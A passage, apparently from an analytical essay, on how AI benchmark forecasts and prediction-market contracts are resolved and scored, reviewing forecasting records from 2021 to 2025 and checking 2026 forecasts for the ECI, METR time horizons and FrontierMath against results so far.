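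Some of these errors must have made models lose points they deserved. If right answers to all 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 57% on the old version. The real ceiling was probably higher, since a model can still give the expected answer to an unclear question. But betting that a model would pass 60 or 70% was clearly a different bet before and after the correction.

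Polymarket's June contract was open from 29 January to 30 June, and its rules name Epoch AI's leaderboard but not a version. Read literally, the rules favour whatever the leaderboard shows on the day, and anyone who took the May notice seriously could trade on the coming change for a month. Manifold's FrontierMath question for 2025 has a clause saying that if there are several versions, the one most comparable to the original counts. That is fairer to people who bet early, and Epoch AI has kept the old version available separately. But the clause would help little if evaluators stopped running new models on the old problems, because the record on that version would then not change, however good the new models were.

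OSWorld changes without numbered versions. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, its maintainers have since rewritten 10% of the instructions, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. Epoch AI first reported the survey's final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Kalshi's terms for the Arena and LiveBench contracts exclude revisions made after a contract expires, so under those terms the first score would have stood. This rule allows prompt payment but can leave a wrong answer in the record.

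An evaluator may also run only part of a test. The survey's final RE-Bench score of 1.13, against a median forecast of 1.1, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. To match the forecast on all seven, the model would have needed to average about 1.03 on the missing two. If it had scored 0.5 on each, its overall average would have been 0.95. The estimated maximum score varies by task, from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average on five tasks is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI also thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. It is therefore impossible to know how accurate the forecast was.

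The survey asked respondents for the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from "medium" to "high", and their median estimate was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework, so Lifland left the question unresolved and nobody received a score for it. Someone could argue that the answer was "no", since the rating never rose.

On an exchange, this choice would have affected traders' payouts. Polymarket's Arena ladder, as listed by Struct, resolves to "no" if the leaderboard permanently disappears. Under the same rule, a "yes" buyer on the persuasion question would have lost the whole stake. Kalshi can instead settle at the last traded price. If that price had matched the survey, a "yes" contract would have paid 40 cents, a profit for anyone who had bought at 25. Voiding a question, though seemingly the most neutral choice,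 can distort a forecasting record if questions about some kinds of outcome are voided more often than others.

One evaluator could publish two very different scores for the same model. Suppose the model gets 60% with standard software used for every company, and 95% with its developer's own software for managing what the model remembers. A contract on whether any model would reach 90% could resolve either way if its rules didn't name the set-up. The ECI question's rules permit scaffolding, so the higher score would seem to count there, but a trader who wanted to compare companies would want the score from the standard software.

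### Fixed rules or a judge

Some markets need no judge. In Polymarket's short-term contracts on the price of Bitcoin, a program compares the average price at the start of a period with the average at the end, so the same data always give the same result. The Defiant reported that after an $85 million dispute on Polymarket, the analyst Eric Conner demanded this kind of settlement for every market. He called UMA's voting "structurally broken".

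Kalshi's LiveBench contract comes close to that ideal, but it has drawbacks. If LiveBench published a wrong score at 9 a.m. on the last day and corrected it at noon, the contract as written would pay out on the wrong score unless Kalshi opened a review. If an unlisted company won, all nine "yes" positions would become worthless, regardless of which of the nine companies did best. Traders can at least see these risks in advance and adjust their prices.

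A judge can avoid such results, but traders then have to predict the judge's decision. In the imaginary contract with the 90% threshold, once the evaluator has published both scores, the only open question is whether the resolver will accept the developer's software. A price of 40 cents would then imply a 40% chance that the resolver accepts it, and would contain no information about AI. Every market with a vague rule has a weaker form of this effect. If traders see a 10% chance that a resolver will choose the less obvious reading, up to ten cents of the price can depend on that choice.

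Discretion suits the ECI question fairly well because the stakes are in play money, the index is quite likely to change during the year, and Lifland knows the subject. He probably cares more about his reputation as a forecaster than about any particular outcome. On an exchange with thousands of dollars on a contract, the losing side has a much stronger motive to contest every judgment, so a fixed rule may be better even if it produces a few silly outcomes. Lifland could remove much of the uncertainty by announcing before the end of the year which edition of the index he will use and the last date in January on which a new test can count.

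## How forecasts made from 2021 to 2025 scored

After a question resolves, a scoring rule measures how accurate the forecast was. If the ECI record ends the year at 176, a forecaster who expected 174 should score better than one who expected 150. Both backed the wrong bucket, though, and some common rules would give them the same score.

### Scoring rules

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In an analysis of its own AI questions, Metaculus notes that always answering 50% scores 0.25 and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. On a question with buckets, the Brier score is the sum of the buckets' squared differences.

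The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the bucket that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Both rules ignore the order of the buckets, so swapping the probabilities of two losing buckets doesn't change the score.

The ranked probability score does take the order into account. It treats each edge between two buckets as a yes-or-no question about whether the final value will be below that edge, and averages the Brier scores of those questions. A forecaster who was only one bucket off gets most of them right. Suppose that the ECI record ends the year between 170 and 175. Using the running totals of Manifold's April prices, the score is:

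(0.018² + 0.037² + 0.096² + 0.275² + 0.447² + 0.189² + 0.079²) / 7 = 0.047

The first four terms are the probabilities below the edges from 155 to 170, which the record passed. The last three are the probabilities above the edges from 175 to 185, which it didn't reach. The table gives this forecast's score for each possible outcome.

| Record ECI score | April price | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
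|---|---|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% | −4.02 | 0.497 |
| 155–160 | 1.9% | −3.96 | 0.359 |
| 160–165 | 6.0% | −2.81 | 0.227 |
| 165–170 | 17.9% | −1.72 | 0.111 |
| 170–175 | 27.8% | −1.28 | 0.047 |
| 175–180 | 25.8% | −1.35 | 0.062 |
| 180–185 | 10.9% | −2.22 | 0.151 |
| 185 or more | 7.9% | −2.54 | 0.271 |

The two rules give opposite results for a record between 180 and 185. The traders' logarithmic score would have been worse than that of an equal split over the eight buckets, which scores −2.08 whatever happens. Their ranked probability score would have been better, at 0.151 against 0.205 for the equal split, because they had put 25.8% on the adjacent bucket, 175–180. If they had swapped that 25.8% with the 1.8% they put on scores below 155, their logarithmic score would have been the same, but their ranked probability score would have worsened to 0.260.

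When forecasters draw a probability curve, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages the Brier scores for every threshold. Metaculus first rescales each question's range to 0–1. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. The CRPS can't be worse than 1 on this scale, while the logarithmic score has no worst value. A Metaculus researcher commenting on the analysis preferred the logarithmic score in theory but thought it probably added noise in practice.

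Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the outcome. For 80% intervals, it should be about 80%. Coverage is easy to understand but doesn't measure how useful the intervals are, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains a benchmark score.

### The Hypermind forecasts of 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test image and video recognition. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results.

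| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been right and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. Both MATH and MMLU test language models, so the two misses probably had a common cause, which makes the evidence against the forecasters somewhat weaker than the 5% figure implies.

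The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. The record almost reached 52% in the first year. Most of the rise came from one language model, Minerva, whose results came out on the day of the deadline. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been around 7%, and the first-year forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The problem was therefore more the low probability the forecasters gave to a sudden jump than their central guess.

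Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $80 per participant. Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, a participant, said that without that limit he would have given more weight to high scores. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile, but gave a 40% chance that a wider spread would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval.

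A separate forecast makes both explanations less convincing for MATH. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH record in 2026. Its forecasters used software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

A reader suggested looking at how fast scores usually rise on a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the record score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH by mid-2021, so its low record score was weak evidence of how hard the benchmark was. One example isn't enough to tell how common such jumps are, but it is a reason to expect them occasionally.

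Forecasts for the following year were much better, though not on Hypermind. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt 2023). The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, so its forecasters had more information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median in July had been 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated combining two published methods would already have given.

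Someone who had forecast on Hypermind thought that its traders knew less about AI and that showing the current record next to the question might have pulled their forecasts down. Another possible reason is that some traders had never updated their old forecasts. Two crowds forecasting the same number in the same summer got very different results, so one platform's track record can't be assumed to apply to another.

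Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, which contained errors that partly cancelled out, so his good result on MATH was partly luck. He expected only some of the possible improvements he listed to happen, but most did. He forgot that larger models would also learn from more data, and that progress can go backwards in some respects. The system that set the 2023 record had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

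### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

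| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 9% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. But all four results were surprises in the same direction, and the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts each time.

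Minerva was again part of the reason. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, just above what Minerva had already scored. The experts seem to have heard about Minerva's result in time. By October everyone could have known about it, and one participant quoted the first Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress, but the final forecasts were still low. In August 2023 Steinhardt checked them against newer Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 25% chance that the 2024 record would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU. If the superforecasters' percentiles had been right, these chances should have been about 5%. The chances of passing the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% on MATH and 30% on MMLU. The experts' distributions were narrower than the superforecasters' but better centred.

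The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their misses on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

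Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI didn't hold overall. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on those. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

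### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey expected much more from AI than the superforecasters had. About 90% thought that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few of the respondents had strong forecasting records.

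*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents could skip questions, and each benchmark question got between 345 and 380 answers. The table gives the median forecasts, the outcomes and the coverage of the 80% intervals, all from Epoch AI's review. The second column shows the records at the time, with two values where OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December changed the record.

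| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

On the four percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average. A forecast that repeated the records at the time would have been off by 40 points, or by 30 using the higher values from after the o3 announcement. Forecasters beat this no-change rule by a wider margin than in 2022, when even combined forecasts barely beat it, although many questions in the 2022 tournament were about things that hardly change.

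Because scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows, errors of different sizes in points can be similar errors in capability. If the curves for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are equally steep, overshooting by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified is about as large an error in capability as undershooting by 12.6 points on OSWorld.

#### What respondents were thinking

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so the reasons below may not be typical.

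The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Many respondents called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny. The survey also gave an outdated record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later found out that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which, added to 45%, would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

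On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to work hard on a benchmark they liked to advertise, and thought its coding tasks suited reasoning models. Some started from o3's 71.7% and argued that scores usually climb quickly from there to the maximum. But OpenAI got that result by taking the best of five attempts, so Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it. The record under the survey's rules was 62% in December. Part of the overshoot may therefore come from starting almost 10 points too high.

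The median forecast of 88% was also slightly above the 87% of problems that at least one model had ever solved in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty and doubted that these faults had held scores down to 80%. If more of the problems are faulty, the forecasters misjudged the benchmark rather than the models.

Forecasts for OSWorld depended on what people thought made the tasks difficult. Those who expected fast progress saw the obstacles as ordinary engineering problems that more money and effort would solve. Others pointed out that models were bad at interpreting images of a screen. Epoch AI thinks the second group overestimated this problem, because a model can do many of the tasks without using images of the screen. The actual score was about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students achieved on the original tasks, but the benchmark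 has since changed, so the comparison is rough.

On RE-Bench, people who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that the tasks give fast feedback and that companies would optimise for them. People who forecast less than 0.9 gave few reasons, and one called their answer a naive guess. Some people forecast more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. They had probably not considered that there was a limit.

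Expecting very rapid AI progress in general didn't always help forecasters. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did particularly well on Cybench, but two of them did worst on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-bench Verified, all because they overestimated the scores. Ajeya Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

#### FrontierMath before and after o3

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, when the FrontierMath record was 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored around 25%, which was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

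According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points below the final outcome of 40.7%, or roughly 10%, and the median afterwards was about 10 points above it, or roughly 50%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before o3 and 275 after it. A different mix would have given a different combined median, so the close match between the actual combined median of 40% and the outcome was largely a coincidence.

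The later group seems to have reacted a little too strongly to a single result. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar mistake. He wrote in May 2025 that the record would clearly pass 50% and that even 75% seemed reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at or below graduate level. He now thinks these levels were a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer with an informal argument.

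#### The intervals

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than 684 independent tests would be, because all the intervals for one benchmark face the same outcome, leaving only five separate tests. When the outcome is close to most forecasters' central guess, even intervals that are too narrow will contain it, which probably raised coverage on RE-Bench. Coverage falls when everyone's guess is off in the same direction, as happened on Cybench.

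The FrontierMath outcome was almost exactly at the overall median, yet nearly a quarter of the intervals did not contain it. This is probably because many early respondents had set theirs far too low, which is consistent with the effect of o3. The 85.8% for OSWorld may be based on the 66.3% score that Epoch AI first reported. Most respondents gave no interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

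Intervals for AI companies' revenue contained the actual value much less often, in 57.7% of 111 cases. The median forecast was about half the actual value, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. Some forecasters may have confused a year's total revenue with December's revenue multiplied by twelve, but this probably contributed little to the error. Of 33 explanations, nine clearly used the right measure, two used the wrong one, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

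By contrast, respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%. The outcome fell within 73% of their intervals.

Forecasts on the survey's yes-or-no questions also scored poorly, but there were only three questions, and the result depends on one disputed resolution. The questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and all three resolved to "yes". The average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But OpenAI had changed its rating system during the year, and in May the organisers had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the average would be 0.141.

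### Reasons to discount the survey's result

The respondents chose to take part, and AI Digest notes that several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. Such a group is likely to expect fast progress, so its forecasts will look skilful when progress is fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, those forecasts would probably have been far off. Respondents may also have copied from each other, which would make the median of their 421 answers less informative than the median of 421 independent answers.

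Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as the others, with an average score of −0.014 compared with +0.059 (individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2). But this comparison is inconclusive, because hardly any respondents were sceptics by the standards of the wider public.

The survey's forecasts for the five benchmarks are also closer to one success than to five, because they were not independent. AI Digest found that people's answers to most questions were correlated, and Epoch AI notes that models' results on the benchmarks are too. A single breakthrough in training can raise all the scores in the same year, so anyone who guessed the overall pace about right would have done well on most questions. Errors can also occur together, as when the Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU both failed.

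The survey gave respondents wrong starting values, which probably lowered their forecasts for Cybench and raised those for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents also answered before the organisers updated the figures. The result is harder to interpret because errors caused by the wrong values don't show how well people can predict the pace of progress.

### Accuracy across whole platforms

Larger samples mix benchmark questions with questions on other subjects. Metaculus (2023) analyzed every AI question that had resolved on its site, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical. The analysis compared the community prediction with the "Metaculus prediction", a second aggregate that gives more weight to people with good track records and then moves the result further from the middle.

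| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.250 | 0.172 |

Metaculus's community prediction beat the uninformed baseline by 17% on yes-or-no questions and by 44% on numerical ones. Critics had called the yes-or-no result close to chance. Metaculus replied that a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, since even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 40% chance will score 0.24 on average. In its simulations, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored worse than the community's 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the forecasters being well calibrated but doesn't prove it.

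The larger advantage on numerical questions is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline spreads its probability evenly over the range the question's author chose, which can be very wide. Beating it may require little more than a rough idea of the current value. The second aggregate also did slightly worse than the community prediction on these questions, probably because the community was already overconfident on some of them and the adjustment increased that overconfidence. An earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, likewise found forecasters too confident on some of the site's AI questions, with surprises in both directions.

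The best evidence on benchmark questions comes from outside the company. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so their forecasts showed no sign of bias when averaged over all the questions.

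The average logarithmic score in that tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly across the range scores 0. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0. Prieto found no link between accuracy and either the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100, or how far ahead they were forecasting. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so the results describe a period when far fewer people followed AI closely.

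An older Metaculus tournament, held with the AI Index between December 2018 and December 2019, had a much better Brier score of 0.146, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). But many of its 100 questions had not yet resolved, and questions that resolve early may be easier to forecast. The score also combines questions about benchmarks with questions about landmark events.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold seems to have published an accuracy figure for AI benchmark questions alone. Manifold's calibration page shows how often events at each price occurred across the site, counting only markets with at least 15 traders. Prieto quotes the company as finding that more traders than that make no significant difference to calibration. The ECI question has enough traders to qualify, but good calibration across thousands of markets on other subjects would be weak evidence about this one. On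 Metaculus, forecasters did far worse in the AI tournament than on the site as a whole.

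## The questions for 2026 against what has happened so far

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2026 yet, because the questions stay open until 31 December and some resolvers may wait for tests that finish in January. But record scores rarely go down, so a forecast can prove too low before the deadline. By early December, Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the ECI was too low, and the traders who bet on FrontierMath Tier 4 in May were far off. The spring forecasts for the ECI on Manifold were within two points of the record.

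### The ECI record

On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI. The model had come out two days earlier. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Manifold's prices had implied a median of 172.1 on 25 March and 174.0 on 19 April. Cotra had forecast 169 in January.

| Release | Record-holder | ECI |
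|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The first five values come from Epoch AI's September data and the last two from the November newsletter, so revisions may explain a small part of the jump between June and September.

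GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on both dates in March and April, so the market's median rose by two points without a new record. To get from 158.6 to 174.0 by the end of the year, the record had to rise at 22 points a year, compared with a trend of 14. The forecast still looked too optimistic in June. A straight line fitted to the thirteen records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 rises by 14.2 points a year, and Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above it.

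The same line reaches about 168 on 9 November and 170 at the end of December. Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points, or roughly five months, ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues also note that the model beat the pre-Astra trend, but they warn that it is just one data point. Cotra's forecast was close to the line, so it was too low mainly because progress was faster than the trend. The traders had bet correctly on faster progress, but a single outcome near the middle of a wide distribution doesn't show much skill.

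#### One point below the edge

A score of 174 is in the 170–175 range, and the next range starts at 175.0. Epoch AI announced a whole number, so the unrounded score is probably between 173.5 and 174.5. A rise of 0.5 to 1.5 points would change which shares pay out.

Epoch AI had just made a change of about that size. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Epoch AI reasonably calls this a small change, but another like it could decide the Manifold question.

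Because the method has changed, Eli Lifland will use the scores as they stand at the end of the year. This also settles whether a score still counts if Epoch AI later lowers it.

The record could cross the edge without anyone testing Claude Fable 5.2 again. Its score depends on its lead over GPT-5, measured against the gap between GPT-5 and the other anchor model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the anchors were 0.84 units apart, which the index stretches to 20 points. A lead of 24 points is then 1.008 units. Suppose that new results raised the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.04 units and left the other two models where they were. The anchors would be 0.80 units apart, and the record would be:

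150 + 20 × 1.008 / 0.80 = 175.2

A revision of about one point to a model from June 2024 would have moved the record by 1.2 points. But the program refits all the models together, so other changes could offset this or add to it.

Recent record-holders' scores have tended to rise after publication. The scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had risen by September, and Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra 167 but had raised it to 169 by November. If Claude Fable 5.2's score rose at a similar rate, it would be very close to 175 at the end of the year. These cases aren't independent, though, because one recomputation changes many models' scores at once.

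The lack of a rounding rule also matters more now, because a score of 174.6 would fall in the higher range if Lifland rounded to whole numbers.

The edge will also determine which of the two spring forecasts was better. The table gives their ranked probability scores, where lower is better.

| Final range | 25 March | 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| 170–175 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 175–180 | 0.093 | 0.062 |

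The traders' extra optimism in April will have made their forecast slightly worse if the record stays at 174, but clearly better if it rises to 175.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

A new model could also raise the record. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), six days after Epoch AI's newsletter came out. It doesn't seem to have a published ECI score yet. It would need to score six points above GPT-6 Astra to reach 175.

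OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Claude Fable 5.2 thus scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra, although its ECI is five points higher. This suggests that a lead on the test is a poor guide to the ECI. The comparison is also uneven because Claude's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, according to IBTimes UK.

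The results OpenAI chose to publish also include gains over GPT-6 Astra of 9 points on a science benchmark and 6.2 points on its own test of long professional projects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the model more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. The ECI depends only on benchmark results, so his complaints don't rule out a high score.

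If Epoch AI finishes testing the model in January, Lifland may still count the result, because the model came out in 2026. Anthropic's next generation is unlikely to produce a similar surprise this year. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. That model probably wouldn't have been ready by the end of the year anyway.

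### METR's time horizon

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours. She explains her reasoning in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate it would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a few hours because growth might have sped up recently.

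Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's forecast then required only one more doubling in almost eleven months. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

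She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The revision is less drastic than it sounds, because going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also suspects that the measure will stop making sense at such lengths. Unlike a one-hour debugging job, a month-long software project consists largely of smaller jobs that several people can usefully share. If AI agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide larger projects among the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. If it worked well, though, the horizon would grow faster than any fixed doubling time implies. A colleague of hers has suggested instead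 measuring how long a large team of people would need.

#### Questions that depend on what METR can measure

In May, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is the most METR can measure reliably with its current tasks, so the result neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 24 hours.

This limit also affects Manifold's contract on whether the horizon will exceed 20 hours in 2026, which was at 89% on 19 April and 96% on 16 June. A model that could do 100-hour tasks wouldn't count unless METR published an estimate above 20 hours, so the price partly reflects how likely traders think METR is to publish one.

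The Manifold question on the doubling time has the same weakness. On 8 March, when it had 63 traders, its prices implied a median of about 3.9 months. At that rate, steady growth from 4.8 hours would bring the horizon to about 40 hours by the end of the year, roughly the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. The market had also become more optimistic, with the probability of a doubling time under three months at 18%, up from 7% when one trader bet 12,000 mana against it.

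The final answer will come from a fitted line, so it can depend on how the resolver treats a lower bound. Suppose a new model set the record three months after Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon reported only as at least 16 hours. If the resolver entered 16 hours, the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to a doubling every 7.2 months. If the true value was 32 hours, the doubling time would be 2.1 months. The other records in the fit would reduce the effect of this error, but it could still move the result by one or more half-month ranges.

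METR's revisions can also distort the answer. One trader pointed out that January's new version of the test raised the estimates for late 2025, which makes growth in 2026 look slower. The rules allow the resolver to use a new set of tasks if it is clearly a successor and about as difficult for tasks of the same length. That would solve the problem if METR finished such a set in time and people agreed that the difficulty was comparable.

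#### The experts' forecasts for the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the 80% horizon, which METR can measure more easily because it falls at shorter task lengths. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. That exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

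The median expert was even more cautious about the longer term, giving a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster's year was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen in early 2027 even at one doubling every seven months.

The experts' two median answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply. To rise from April's record of 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, the record would have to double about every seven months, but to rise from 3.4 to eight hours by the end of 2030, it would have to double only every 39 months. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, while others probably answered the second question without calculating what their first answer implied. Because these are medians, perhaps no single expert gave both answers.

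### FrontierMath

The record score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 was 40.7% in December 2025. Manifold traders put the chance of a score of 80% or more in 2026 at 86% on 19 April and 99% by 16 June. In May, traders betting real money on Polymarket put the chance of a score of at least 90% before 2027 at 23%.

Between the April and June prices, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems. The two prices alone can't show how much each event contributed to the change.

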